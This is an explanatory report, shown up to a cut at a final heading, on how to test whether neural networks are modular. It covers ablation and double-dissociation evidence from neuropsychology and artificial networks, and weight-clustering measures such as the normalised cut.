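# Testing whether a neural network is modular: structural, functional, representational and causal evidence, what each can refute, and how to combine them

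## What a claim of modularity says, and the four ways to test it

A neural network is modular if it divides into parts, called modules, that each do one job largely independently of the rest. The idea is among the oldest in neuroscience, where it concerns regions of the brain, and researchers now apply it to artificial networks, including the large language models that run chatbots. They disagree about what they find. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, report that six such models handle language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning with largely distinct sets of neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, think a confusion underlies the view, which they call widespread, that networks lack modular organisation because single neurons contribute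 to several functions.

Saying that part of a network "does" a task, such as language or arithmetic, could mean that the part must be active while the network performs the task, or that the network must fail at the task without it. A part can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

### Neurons, weights, layers and activations

An artificial neural network consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result, called the neuron's activation, is passed to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the final layer's outputs are right often enough. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

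*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) represents a layer's activations as a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. A "part" of the network can be a set of columns of this table, a set of weights or, less obviously, a direction defined by a weighted combination of many columns.

As a toy example of the diagonal kind, suppose one neuron's activation is always *x* + *y* and its neighbour's is always *x* − *y*, where *x* tracks the answer to a sum and *y* tracks whether a noun is plural. Each neuron responds to both quantities, so neither looks like an arithmetic neuron. But half the sum of the two activations is *x*, and half their difference is *y*, so the two quantities lie in separate directions of the pair's joint activity. A set of such directions spans a subspace, and a subspace can be a module even when no neuron inside it is.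 The confusion Saha and colleagues have in mind is treating "the neurons are not specialised" as if it meant "the computation is not modular".

### A form of the claim that can fail

A fully specified claim of modularity has the form "part S serves task A more than task B, by measure M, compared with baseline N." For example, the claim might be that 200 specific neurons in the twelfth layer serve addition more than subject–verb agreement, measured by the accuracy the network loses on each task when someone switches them off, compared with switching off 200 other neurons chosen at random from the same layer.

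A claim that leaves any of the letters open is very hard to refute. If researchers don't fix S in advance, they can answer a failed test by saying that the module must be somewhere else. Without a task B, almost anything passes, because deleting the layer that reads the input would ruin addition as thoroughly as deleting a module for addition. If M is open, a researcher who finds that removing the neurons made no difference can still call them "involved" because they were active during sums. Without N, nobody can tell whether a loss of five points is large, since removing any 200 neurons might have lowered the score by as much.

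The general principle is falsifiability. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, call a claim falsifiable if targeted tests or interventions could, in principle, prove it wrong. An experiment tests a claim only if it could actually produce a result that would count against the claim. The principle comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) brought it to the study of neural networks in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, where they complained that researchers had come to rely on striking pictures and intuitive labels that no result could contradict.

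They also show how to repair a bad claim by taking one sentence through four versions. The first is "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function", where a DNN is a deep neural network and a feature-selective neuron responds mainly to one feature of the input, such as curves. Nothing could refute this, because nobody knows what it would be like for these neurons not to be the "foundation". The second is that if selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist. This could be false, but it is still weak, because some might exist by chance. The third is that removing the selective neurons should lower accuracy. The fourth is that removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on images with round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival prediction that if the network relies on directions across many neurons instead, removing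 the curve direction should do more harm than removing single neurons. This version only implies a task B (images with nothing round in them), but it has a part, a measure and a comparison, and its two predictions cannot both be right.

The word "module" has itself been loosely defined. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor listed nine features of a mental module. The most important was that it works only from its own inputs and its own store of information. He counted a system as modular if it had most of the nine "to some interesting extent", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009). Later work, including *Modularity in Cognition*, made functional specialisation the core of the notion instead. *Moving Forward (and Beyond) the Modularity Debate* finds that neither account specifies how narrow a system's inputs, or how few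 its functions, must be for it to count as a module.

### Four kinds of test

A structural test uses only the network's wiring. Researchers look for groups of neurons with dense or strong connections inside each group and sparse or weak ones between groups, then compare the result with what random wiring would give, usually with a score called Q. The network passes if the grouping is clearly tighter than chance. The method is attractive because it doesn't require running the network on a task, but researchers can't tell from the wiring alone what a group is for. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), forcing the weights into tight clusters produced structural modules, but it reduced accuracy, and the clusters did not take on meaningful roles in the task.

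In a functional test, researchers record a network's activity without changing the network. They give it task A, then task B, and record which neurons are active during each. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many sub-networks called experts, so researchers can record which experts receive tokens on each task. A part passes if it responds more, or receives tokens more often, on its own task than on others. This margin is usually called selectivity, but the same word is also used for how much more a part *matters* to its own task than to others, so it helps to say each time whether the word refers to response or effect.

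A neuron can respond selectively without mattering much to the network's performance. Leavitt and Morcos review the case of a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers removed it, the model's ability to detect sentiment hardly changed. When Morcos and colleagues removed neurons from image classifiers one at a time, highly selective neurons were no more important than unselective ones. But another group removed several neurons at once and found that selectivity helped mildly, and in language models the neurons that were selective for linguistic features did matter more than the rest. A selective response is therefore some reason to expect an effect, but a poor substitute for measuring one. Béna and Goodman, whose *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025) studies the link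 between wiring and function in small networks, borrow two neuroscientists' comparison to filming a car's speedometer, which shows the car's speed but very little about what moves it.

Representational tests examine what information a part's activity carries. The standard tool is a probe, a small separate network trained to predict some fact from the main network's activations while the main network stays frozen. Béna and Goodman built networks with two halves, each with its own handwritten digit as input, and trained a probe to identify a digit from the activity of one half alone. A half counts as specialised if a probe can identify its own digit and does much worse on the other one. Other representational tests use geometry. Saha and colleagues find an image's nearest neighbours within one subspace and count how many show the same scene and how many share the same artistic style. If neighbours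 share scenes in one subspace and styles in another, the network represents the two kinds of information in separate subspaces.

This leaves open whether the network uses the information, since a probe can read a fact that no later layer uses. It can also be unclear which information is encoded. Lee and colleagues imagine a system that translates from English to Spanish and has learned from texts in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that fires for doctors also fires for men on every sentence in the data, so its activity on those sentences can't show which of the two it encodes. Finding out requires new inputs that include doctors who aren't men or men who aren't doctors.

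In causal tests, researchers change a part of the network and measure what happens to its behaviour. The most common change is ablation, which means removing a part or replacing its activity; neuroscientists and older network studies call it a lesion. Han and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with the value it would take on an altered version of the same problem with a different right answer, and repeated the work with zeros and with the neuron's average value. The choice of replacement can affect the measured harm. For example, a neuron may never normally take the value zero, and then some of the harm comes from giving the later layers an unfamiliar input.

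Ablation tests whether the network can do a task without the part, but testing whether the part can do the task alone requires deleting the rest of the network instead. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) describes a way to do both. The method is to freeze the weights, then train a mask that keeps or deletes each one, with pressure to delete any that the target task doesn't need. The surviving weights are the candidate module. Inverting the mask then deletes the module and keeps the rest. If only the target task needs the module's weights, the remaining network should fail at that task but still do the complementary task well.

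Passing the causal test is the strongest single result of the four for the claim that a part *serves* a task, because the test measures effects on behaviour directly. It still gives little evidence of how the part does its work. Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation also cannot show whether a network had to develop selective neurons, because it removes them from a network that trained with them in place. They therefore penalised selective responses during training, and found that the networks performed about as well without them and sometimes better.

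The tests could be divided differently. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) sort much the same tools by the three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed: what a system computes, by what procedure, and in what physical parts. They place selectivity and causal manipulation under physical parts, and probing and geometry under procedure. They hold that no level gives a complete picture alone. The same is true of the four tests. Each test also depends on auxiliary assumptions, which are things besides the claim itself that must be true for the claim to predict any result.

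### Two meanings of "functional modularity"

Papers use "functional modularity" for quite different measurements. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization in Recurrent* (2025) computes a functional modularity score from the correlations between neurons' activities, without intervening on the network, and a separate structural score from the weights. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) instead uses the phrase to mean the ability to do a task independently. Its functional modules are parts that, when extracted from the network, keep their accuracy on their own rules and lose accuracy on the others.

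Other uses of "functional" do not fit this distinction neatly. Béna and Goodman define functional modularity as the degree to which modules perform specialised and distinct functions, and measure it by probing, correlation and ablation. Saha and colleagues apply the term only to parts that pass an ablation test. Klabunde and colleagues use "functional" to refer to a network's final outputs rather than to any of its parts.

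Readers who confuse functional tests with causal ones can easily mistake a correlation for the result of an ablation. In this report, a functional test is one in which researchers observe activity or selection without intervening. A test is causal if they remove, isolate or overwrite a part, whatever the paper's title calls it.

### Ablation by numbers

A hypothetical network does two tasks. In task A it says whether a sum is correct, and in task B it chooses which of two verb forms agrees with the subject. Random guessing would score 50% on either task. A researcher suspects that group S, 200 neurons in one layer, is used for arithmetic, and that group T, another 200 neurons in the same layer, is used for grammar.

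| Condition | Task A: arithmetic | Task B: grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 90% | 92% |
| Group S removed | 55% | 89% |
| Group T removed | 87% | 60% |
| 200 random neurons removed (average of 100 draws) | 86% | 88% |

Removing S lowers the arithmetic score by 35 points, to near the level of guessing, and the grammar score by 3 points. The 3-point drop is the off-target effect, the harm to a task that S is not supposed to serve. On its own, this row fits the claim about S, but it also fits the possibility that arithmetic is the more fragile of the two tasks and degrades first under any serious damage.

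The row for T rules out that explanation. Removing T lowers the grammar score by 32 points and the arithmetic score by only 3, so some serious damage leaves arithmetic largely intact. The full pattern, where damage to one part harms A and spares B while damage to another harms B and spares A, is called a double dissociation. Saha and colleagues call it the gold standard for establishing modularity in neuroscience. Béna and Goodman are more wary, and cite work in which single-lesion experiments were misleading, even when they showed double dissociations.

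The bottom row is the null baseline, the result to expect without specialisation. Removing 200 random neurons lowers the score on each task by 4 points, so the number of neurons removed does not explain either group's main effect. If random removal had lowered the arithmetic score by 33 points, the 35-point drop from removing S would be almost no evidence of specialisation.

However, an average doesn't show how much the random groups vary. The researcher should therefore compute the gap between the two losses for each of the 100 random groups and count how many reach the gap for S, which is 35 − 3 = 32 points. If none does, S stands out. If twenty do, groups like S are common in this network, and the claim is doubtful even though the averages seem to support it.

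A researcher who finds S by trying a thousand groups and keeping the one with the largest gap will find a large gap in almost any network, modular or not. To avoid this, the researcher can choose S using one set of problems and measure the losses on another.

### Controls

A baseline helps researchers avoid misreading one network, but it cannot show that their method works. To test the method, they need other networks already known to have the property (positive controls) or to lack it (negative controls). *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) treats this as a matter of severe testing, which considers how likely the method would be to reveal that a supposed mechanism was absent if it were. It suggests trying methods on systems whose design principles the researchers know.

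A method for detecting modules needs a positive control, which is a network known to have them. Saha and colleagues trained small recurrent networks (networks whose activity at each step feeds into the next) on a set of cognitive tasks. In one type of network, 74% of the neurons specialised in one of two unrelated tasks, and removing groups of neurons produced a double dissociation. If a method finds no modules in that network, its negative results on other networks are not good evidence that modules are absent.

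Negative controls catch the opposite error. The best-known example of their use comes from a neighbouring field that studies saliency methods, which highlight the regions of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. The results are persuasive because the highlighted regions make sense, such as the ears when the network labels an image "cat". Leavitt and Morcos recount that when Adebayo and colleagues replaced all of a trained network's weights with random ones, many of the methods produced nearly the same picture. Those methods were tracing edges in the image, so they would have highlighted the ears even for a network that had never been trained to recognise cats.

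## Double dissociations in systems without matching modules

Since at least 1978, researchers have run negative controls for the double dissociation by damaging artificial networks that have no separate module for either of two tasks. Opposite deficits often appear anyway. How much this matters depends on what the inference from double dissociations to separate modules was meant to show, and neuropsychologists developed that inference to study patients rather than networks.

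### From patients to modules

In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber was trying to work out what the temporal lobes do. Damage to them on both sides of the brain makes people worse at telling things apart by sight. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, separates the question of whether other areas also take part in visual discrimination from the question of whether the temporal lobes take part in anything else. A patient who fails tests of sight but passes tests of touch doesn't settle the second question, since visual discrimination may just be the more fragile ability. Teuber knew of a similar difference in fragility from Karl Lashley's work on rats. Damage to more than 15% of the cortex, in any location, disrupted a rat's habit of running a complex maze, while the habit of running a simpler maze survived damage of up to 50%. That pattern is no reason to believe in a module for complex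 mazes. Teuber therefore asked for a second patient, with damage somewhere else, who showed the reverse pattern.

The best-known pair of patients comes from research on memory. In the 1960s the dominant model held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. Patient HM fitted this model because, after surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes, he could still repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to memory. Patient KF did not fit it. After a severe head injury, he could recall only the first of two digits, yet he scored normally on a test of learning new pairs of words. When Elizabeth Warrington first described KF to her colleague Tim Shallice, she called the case theoretically impossible. Psychologists then moved towards models with a route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store.

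KF provided most of the evidence in this example, because the old model implied that a patient like him could not exist. Chater (2003) argues more generally, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it.

The inference from patients needs auxiliary assumptions. According to Davies, the main ones are that brain damage can remove components but doesn't create new ones, and that all healthy people have the same components, so two patients can provide evidence about one architecture. Later neuropsychologists dropped Teuber's requirement that the two patients have damage in different places. Artificial networks satisfy the assumptions far better than patients do. Researchers can damage two copies of the same network, they know exactly which connections they removed, and the network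 doesn't reorganise itself unless they retrain it. If the inference fails in a network, the failure is therefore not due to a violation of these assumptions.

### What a double dissociation rules out

Shallice showed in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988) that two patients can have opposite deficits even if both tasks depend on one system. Suppose performance on task I stays high until damage is severe and then drops sharply, while performance on task II falls steadily. A lightly damaged patient might score 95% on task I and 70% on task II, and a badly damaged one 10% and 30%. Each patient does better on a different task, but they differ only in how much of the system they have lost. Shallice calls this a resource artefact.

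His remedy is to compare the patients with each other on each task. Patient A must do better than patient B on task I, and B must do better than A on task II. Let *r* be how much of the single system each patient has left, and assume that having more of it never makes performance worse. Then *r* must be larger for A to explain the result on task I, but larger for B to explain the result on task II. Both cannot be true, so one system with one resource cannot produce the pattern. The badly damaged patient above is worse at both tasks and so fails this test.

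A double dissociation that meets the criteria still has several possible explanations. The system could have two parts that both serve both tasks, with task I relying more on the first part and task II more on the second. It might also have no discrete parts. Shallice's example is a pair of patients, one with a blind spot 15 degrees from the centre of gaze and the other with a blind spot at 9 degrees. They form a double dissociation, but it would be odd to call the cells for 9 degrees and the cells for 15 degrees separate modules.

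Chater gives examples of double dissociations outside the brain. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns, although both foods pass through the same digestive system and are processed in the same way apart from some small chemical differences. Someone with blisters from throwing the javelin may still be able to put the shot, and someone with blisters from the shot put may still be able to throw the javelin, because the two events press on different parts of the same hand. His third example depends on back-up strategies. Healthy people use their legs and right hand both to pick fruit and to write on a blackboard. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write with it, while someone with injured legs can write from a chair but cannot pick fruit from one. Chater concludes that double dissociation,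 as an abstract principle, cannot reliably uncover cognitive structure.

Davies agrees that the inference is not a proof, and replies that it never had to be one. He treats it as inference to the best explanation, in which researchers compare the hypotheses they take seriously and favour the one that best accounts for all the evidence. Bayes' theorem gives part of this a precise form. Writing DD for the double dissociation, "two" for a theory with two separate routes and "one" for a theory with a single route:

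P(two | DD) / P(one | DD) = [P(DD | two) / P(DD | one)] × [P(two) / P(one)]

The first ratio on the right measures how much the evidence should change the odds. If other evidence favours a single route over two by ten to one, and a double dissociation is five times likelier with two routes, a single route is still favoured by two to one. On this view, a single-route network that produces a double dissociation shows only that P(DD | one) is above zero. How often such networks produce double dissociations, and under what kind of damage, matters much more.

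### Plaut's reading network

The most cited counterexample is Plaut (1995), *Double dissociation without modularity*, which concerns a network that Plaut and Shallice had built to model deep dyslexia. People with this disorder misread words as others with related meanings, such as "tree" for "forest", and some have far more trouble with abstract words than with concrete ones. Patient PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words, while patient CAV read 36% and 55%. PW did better than CAV on concrete words and worse on abstract ones, so the pair passes Shallice's stricter test. A natural explanation would be that the brain has separate modules for concrete and abstract words.

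According to Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, the network that Plaut and Shallice trained on 40 words had 32 input units for letters in particular positions, 98 units for features of meaning and 61 output units for speech sounds. A layer of 10 hidden units connected the letters to the meanings, and another 10 connected the meanings to the sounds. The meaning units also exchanged signals with 10 "clean-up" units, and the sound units had a similar set.

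The network reads a word in two stages. The letters first produce a rough version of the meaning, and the loop through the clean-up units then pulls this towards the exact learned pattern. This pattern is called an attractor because it is stable and draws in nearby patterns. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, and their features tended to occur together, so training produced stronger attractors for them. Abstract words gained less from the clean-up stage and depended more on an accurate first version.

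Plaut damaged each stage separately. When he removed 20% of the connections from the letters to the hidden units, the network became very bad at abstract words but lost less of its ability with concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units harmed its performance on concrete words more. But every word used both sets of connections, and neither set was a module for one type of word.

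Bullinaria thinks the disagreement over this result is mostly about terminology. The two sites do contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and he would rather describe how a model works than argue over whether to call its parts modules. With the form of claim set out earlier, we can say more exactly that the letter-to-hidden connections serve abstract words more than concrete words, measured by accuracy lost, but that concrete words also need the job they do. A researcher who knew only the deficits could correctly infer that the network had two different parts and still be wrong about what each of them does.

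Plaut also found that damage to either site occasionally produced the deficit that usually followed damage to the other, according to Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*. This is more troubling for studies of single patients. Malharin and colleagues tested whether the same thing would happen in a simpler network. Its 51 letter units were connected directly to 113 meaning units, which were also connected to one another. They trained 10 versions on 80 words, made 10 copies of each and randomly removed between 10% and 80% of the connections from one set at a time.

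Damage to the letter-to-meaning connections harmed abstract words more on average, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units harmed concrete words more in almost every copy. So damage to the letter-to-meaning connections could produce both halves of a double dissociation, but damage to the connections among the meaning units could not. Malharin and colleagues used a lenient criterion, though. They measured the distance between the network's output and the correct pattern of features, and counted any copy with a larger distance for concrete words as an instance of the rarer deficit, however small the difference. Concrete words also have more features to get wrong, so equal distances need not mean equal impairment.

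### Small networks and random damage

In Plaut's main result, the two sites had different functions. Bullinaria and Chater had asked in 1995 whether opposite deficits could also arise in a network without such a division. According to Bullinaria's later review, they trained networks with one hidden layer on 224 regular items, which followed a consistent rule, plus either 32 less regular items or 16 random ones. They then removed hidden units or connections at random, shrank all the weights, or added noise to them.

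In small networks, damage could impair either regular or irregular items more. As the networks grew, the cases in which regular items suffered more disappeared, leaving a single dissociation in which irregular items were more fragile. This difference arises during training, because a weight change that helps one regular item usually helps the others too. Regular items therefore end up further from the threshold between a right and a wrong answer, and it takes more damage to push them over it.

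The double dissociations in small networks have a different cause. Each output unit adds up contributions from the hidden units. Suppose three hidden units contribute +6, −5 and +1, for a total of +2. Losing the first unit changes the total to −4 and reverses the output. A unit like this acts almost as a module, and which items are impaired depends on which unit is lost. Bullinaria checked for the problem by dividing each contribution by the total. In a network with 30 hidden units, many contributions were larger than the total, while in one with 100 hidden units very few were. He advises using tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units needed for the task. Plaut's hidden layers had 10 units each, so the occasional reversed deficits in his network may be partly due to its small size. Plaut's average result has a separate explanation, based on the features of the words,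 and Bullinaria accepts it.

Larger networks can still produce double dissociations. Bullinaria later trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, and varied how often the irregular ones appeared. When they appeared about 30 times as often as the regular ones, light damage mostly harmed regular items and heavy damage mostly harmed irregular ones. By removing the right number of hidden units from one copy and the right number of connections from another, he could obtain a double dissociation that passed Shallice's stricter test. This took careful balancing, but he points out that a similar balance could occur in real languages, where irregular words tend to die out or become regular unless people use them often.

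Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, measured how much the effects of random damage vary. Their network had 130 input units, 200 hidden units and 160 output units, and learned to produce the plurals of 2,280 English nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs. Only 26 of the nouns and 122 of the verbs were irregular. They made 1,065 damaged copies of the trained network, removing a different random 3% of the connections from each, and scored each copy as a percentage of the intact network's performance.

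Although every copy was damaged equally severely, the scores for each type of word varied, roughly following a bell curve. Scores for different types were only partly correlated, so some copies did well on irregular nouns and badly on regular verbs, and others did the opposite. Juola and Plunkett argue that the patients described in journals could be like the copies at the edges of these curves. Most people with head injuries have no interesting pattern of symptoms, and journals report the ones who do.

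The result is weaker for some comparisons than for others. The intact network got only 20 of the 26 irregular nouns right, so each further noun it got wrong lowered its score by 5 percentage points, and scores on such a short test will fluctuate. In the comparison between regular and irregular verbs, almost no points on the graph showed far better performance on irregular verbs.

Plunkett and Bandelow (2006) quantified that comparison in a larger experiment, which Davies reports in detail. They made 13,720 random lesions, each removing 580 connections, or 1% of the total. They called performance intact if it stayed at 95% or more of the undamaged level, and impaired if it fell to 50% or less. By this standard, 126 copies had intact performance on regular verbs and impaired performance on irregular ones, while one copy had the reverse.

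Davies uses these counts to estimate the probability of a double dissociation given a single route at about 1.3 in a million. This is the chance of getting the pair, in either order, from two copies picked at random (2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720)). A low probability counts against the single route only if the pair is more likely with two routes. Davies suggests testing this by inflicting the same random damage on a network with separate routes for regular and irregular verbs. Neuropsychologists also don't pick two patients at random. If they see thousands of patients and write up the striking ones, the relevant probability is that of finding at least one such pair in the whole series, and Plunkett and Bandelow's series contained one.

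The imbalance between 126 and 1 is informative too. Plunkett and Bandelow argue that a single-route account predicts that one deficit will be much more common than the other, while a modular account makes no such prediction. The relative frequency of the two deficits can therefore help to distinguish theories that both allow a double dissociation.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

The results in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) were not due to chance. The study applied methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari video game console. Engineers understand this chip completely, so we can check whether a method gives the right answer. The study used a simulation accurate to each of the chip's 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits.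 The simulation could run three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games but not the others. Some of these transistors were needed for only one game. A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong and another needed only for Space Invaders form a double dissociation, in which the location of each lesion is known precisely and nothing else is damaged.

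Jonas and Kording call the conclusion that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to circuits for simple operations, such as adding binary numbers, and a game fails to start if it needs an operation that the damaged circuit can no longer perform. Whether the other two games need the same operation depends on how their programmers wrote them. With three different games, damaging the same transistor might stop all of them or none.

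The processor has modules, such as registers, which store numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which adds and subtracts them. But none of its modules corresponds to a game. Jonas and Kording think they could have learned more from removing transistors if they had been able to isolate a single function, for instance by making the processor repeat one mathematical operation. They also doubt that finding where a function is located, at any scale, amounts to understanding how the system computes.

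### Which checks would catch which cases

Averaging over many lesions is the obvious answer to Juola and Plunkett's result, and they recommend it themselves. Researchers can damage the same network repeatedly and average the results, which they can't do with a patient. In Juola and Plunkett's network, all the random lesions came from one distribution, and on average regular words did better than irregular ones. The opposite deficits appeared in pairs of individual damaged copies, so comparing means would not have produced them. Averaging also deals with much of the noise in small networks and with the reversed deficits in Plaut's network. It doesn't remove Plaut's main result, because the averages for the two lesion sites differed in opposite directions. It also doesn't help with the processor, which is deterministic, so removing the same transistor would stop the same game every time.

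Comparing a chosen part with random parts of the same size guards against a related mistake. Suppose a researcher claims that 1% of a network's connections serve irregular verbs. Plunkett and Bandelow's experiment supplies the null baseline. In it, 126 of 13,720 random sets (nearly 1%) produced a severe and selective deficit in irregular verbs, so a search through a few hundred sets would probably find one. The comparison is less useful for Plaut's network, because the letter-to-hidden connections do matter more to abstract words, and a random sample from across the network should have a weaker bias. The comparison would probably miss the mistake in the processor too. About 11% of its transistors stopped some games and not others, so a transistor that does this is unusual and its effect is not due to chance.

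Both cases need tests on more tasks. If researchers ran the damaged processor on hundreds of programs, they would find that disabling a transistor in the adding circuit stops many programs unrelated to Donkey Kong. Tests of single operations would be more informative, especially if they measured how much went wrong in each, because whether a game starts reveals very little. If a part serves only Donkey Kong, damaging it should disrupt only that game, whereas if it helps to add numbers, the damage should disrupt programs in proportion to how much they rely on addition.

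Bullinaria's review gives an example of this in a neural network. Virginia Marchman had reported in 1993 that damage to a network trained on past tenses harmed regular verbs more than irregular ones, the opposite of what Bullinaria and Chater had found. But she had shown the network irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones. Bullinaria separated the effects of regularity and frequency, which Marchman's two categories could not do, by training a network on frequent and infrequent items of both the regular and irregular kinds. Within each kind, frequent items resisted damage better than infrequent ones, and a large enough difference in frequency could make irregular items more robust than regular ones.

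In Chater's allergy example, testing more foods would help. Isolating the supposed module, as *Are Neural Nets Modular?* does with masks, would also help, because the component specific to prawns couldn't digest them without the rest of the digestive system.

A misleading dissociation is hardest to detect in Plaut's network, because its concrete words were designed to have more features of meaning than its abstract words. Testing more words of the same kind would only repeat the original pattern. A researcher would need to train the network on some concrete words with few features and some abstract words with many, and then damage it again. If the letter-to-hidden connections mattered most to words with few features, whether concrete or abstract, the original deficit would have depended on the number of features rather than on concreteness.

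## Groups in the wiring that may or may not do separate jobs

Before researchers can damage part of a network, they have to decide where that part begins and ends. Plaut could use the stages he had designed, but most trained networks have no obvious divisions apart from their layers. A structural test is one way to find some.

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues looked for tightly connected groups of neurons in ordinary image classifiers. The paper replaced an earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). The new title is better because it describes the wiring without implying, as "modular" does, that the groups have separate jobs.

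### Turning weights into groups

Filan and colleagues treat a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and each weight is an edge whose strength is the weight's absolute value. A weight of −2 therefore connects two neurons as strongly as a weight of +2, although with the negative weight one neuron suppresses the other and with the positive weight it excites it.

To score a grouping, they use the normalised cut, or n-cut. For a group X, let W(X, rest) be the total strength of the edges from X to neurons outside it. Let vol(X) be the total strength of all the edges attached to X's neurons, counting an edge inside X twice, once from each end. For *k* groups:

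n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ)

Suppose a small network has two groups, with a total edge strength of 4 inside each group and 2 between them. Each group's volume is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, because each internal edge is counted at both ends. Each term is therefore 2/10, and the n-cut is 0.4. Dividing this by the number of groups gives 0.2, the share of edge strength that leaves the average group. A lower n-cut means tighter groups. Dividing by volume also discourages splitting off a single weakly connected neuron, because all of its edges would leave its group and its term would be 1, the highest possible value.

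Checking every possible grouping would take far too long, so Filan and colleagues use an approximation called spectral clustering. It uses the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph to give each neuron a position, which tends to place strongly connected neurons close together. It then groups nearby neurons. Researchers have to choose the number of groups, and Filan and colleagues used 12 in their main experiments.

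A network can have a low n-cut just because its weights are uneven, since any unevenness makes some grouping possible. For instance, a network in which most weights are zero is easier to divide than a dense one, even if the zeros are in random places. As a null baseline, Filan and colleagues therefore made 50 copies of each trained network and shuffled the weights within each layer. Shuffling changes only where the weights are, so if the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 copies, the way training arranged the weights must have contributed to the grouping.

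### What pruning and dropout changed

The main experiments used networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Filan and colleagues pruned the networks, removing 90% of the weights, because pressure to save connections may be what makes biological networks modular. They trained some networks with dropout, which sets a random selection of activations to zero at each training step, and others with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero. The table shows the average n-cut of five networks trained in each way.

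| Training | Trained networks | Shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, not pruned | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, not pruned | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Standard, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |

Pruning lowered the n-cut of the standard networks by more than 1, but it lowered the n-cut of their shuffled copies almost as much, so most of the drop came from having fewer weights. The gap between the trained and shuffled networks, which is due to how the weights are arranged, grew from 0.14 to 0.30. Dropout increased the gap in pruned networks to 0.90.

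Even these groups are not very separate. About 70% of the edge strength leaves the average group (8.35 divided by 12), compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. The 2020 version described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", and the same is true here.

Filan and colleagues found that dropout made the wiring more clustered. This was surprising because dropout might be expected to spread connections out, since a neuron can't rely on a few inputs that may disappear. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, also expected dropout to reduce clustering, in their case among neurons with similar activity, and found that it increased it. In their networks, dropout made some neurons behave like near-copies of one another, perhaps so that the next layer could still get the information if one of them dropped out. They suggest that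 this may also explain Filan and colleagues' result. If so, some of the groups consist of neurons that back each other up rather than neurons that do a separate job from the rest of the network.

The L1 networks show another problem with the score. Their shuffled copies were far easier to divide than the trained networks, and Filan and colleagues describe the effects of such penalties as irregular. With a related penalty, L2, they sometimes got n-cuts near zero because a few small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. A very low n-cut may therefore reflect only a few neurons. They reasonably retrained those networks until the problem went away.

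The result also depends on the number of groups. With 4, 7 or 10 groups, most pruned networks had lower n-cuts than all 320 of their shuffled copies, but with 2 groups, none of the 40 networks did.

The result also doesn't hold for every kind of network. Filan and colleagues tested convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, by treating each filter's output as one neuron. After pruning, none of the small convolutional networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies. Among medium-sized ones trained on small photographs, those with both dropout and pruning usually did. Six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs, each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. But the differences could be tiny. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, while its copies averaged 4.185. This 1.4% difference was still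 statistically clear because the copies' scores hardly varied.

### Groups in networks that memorised noise

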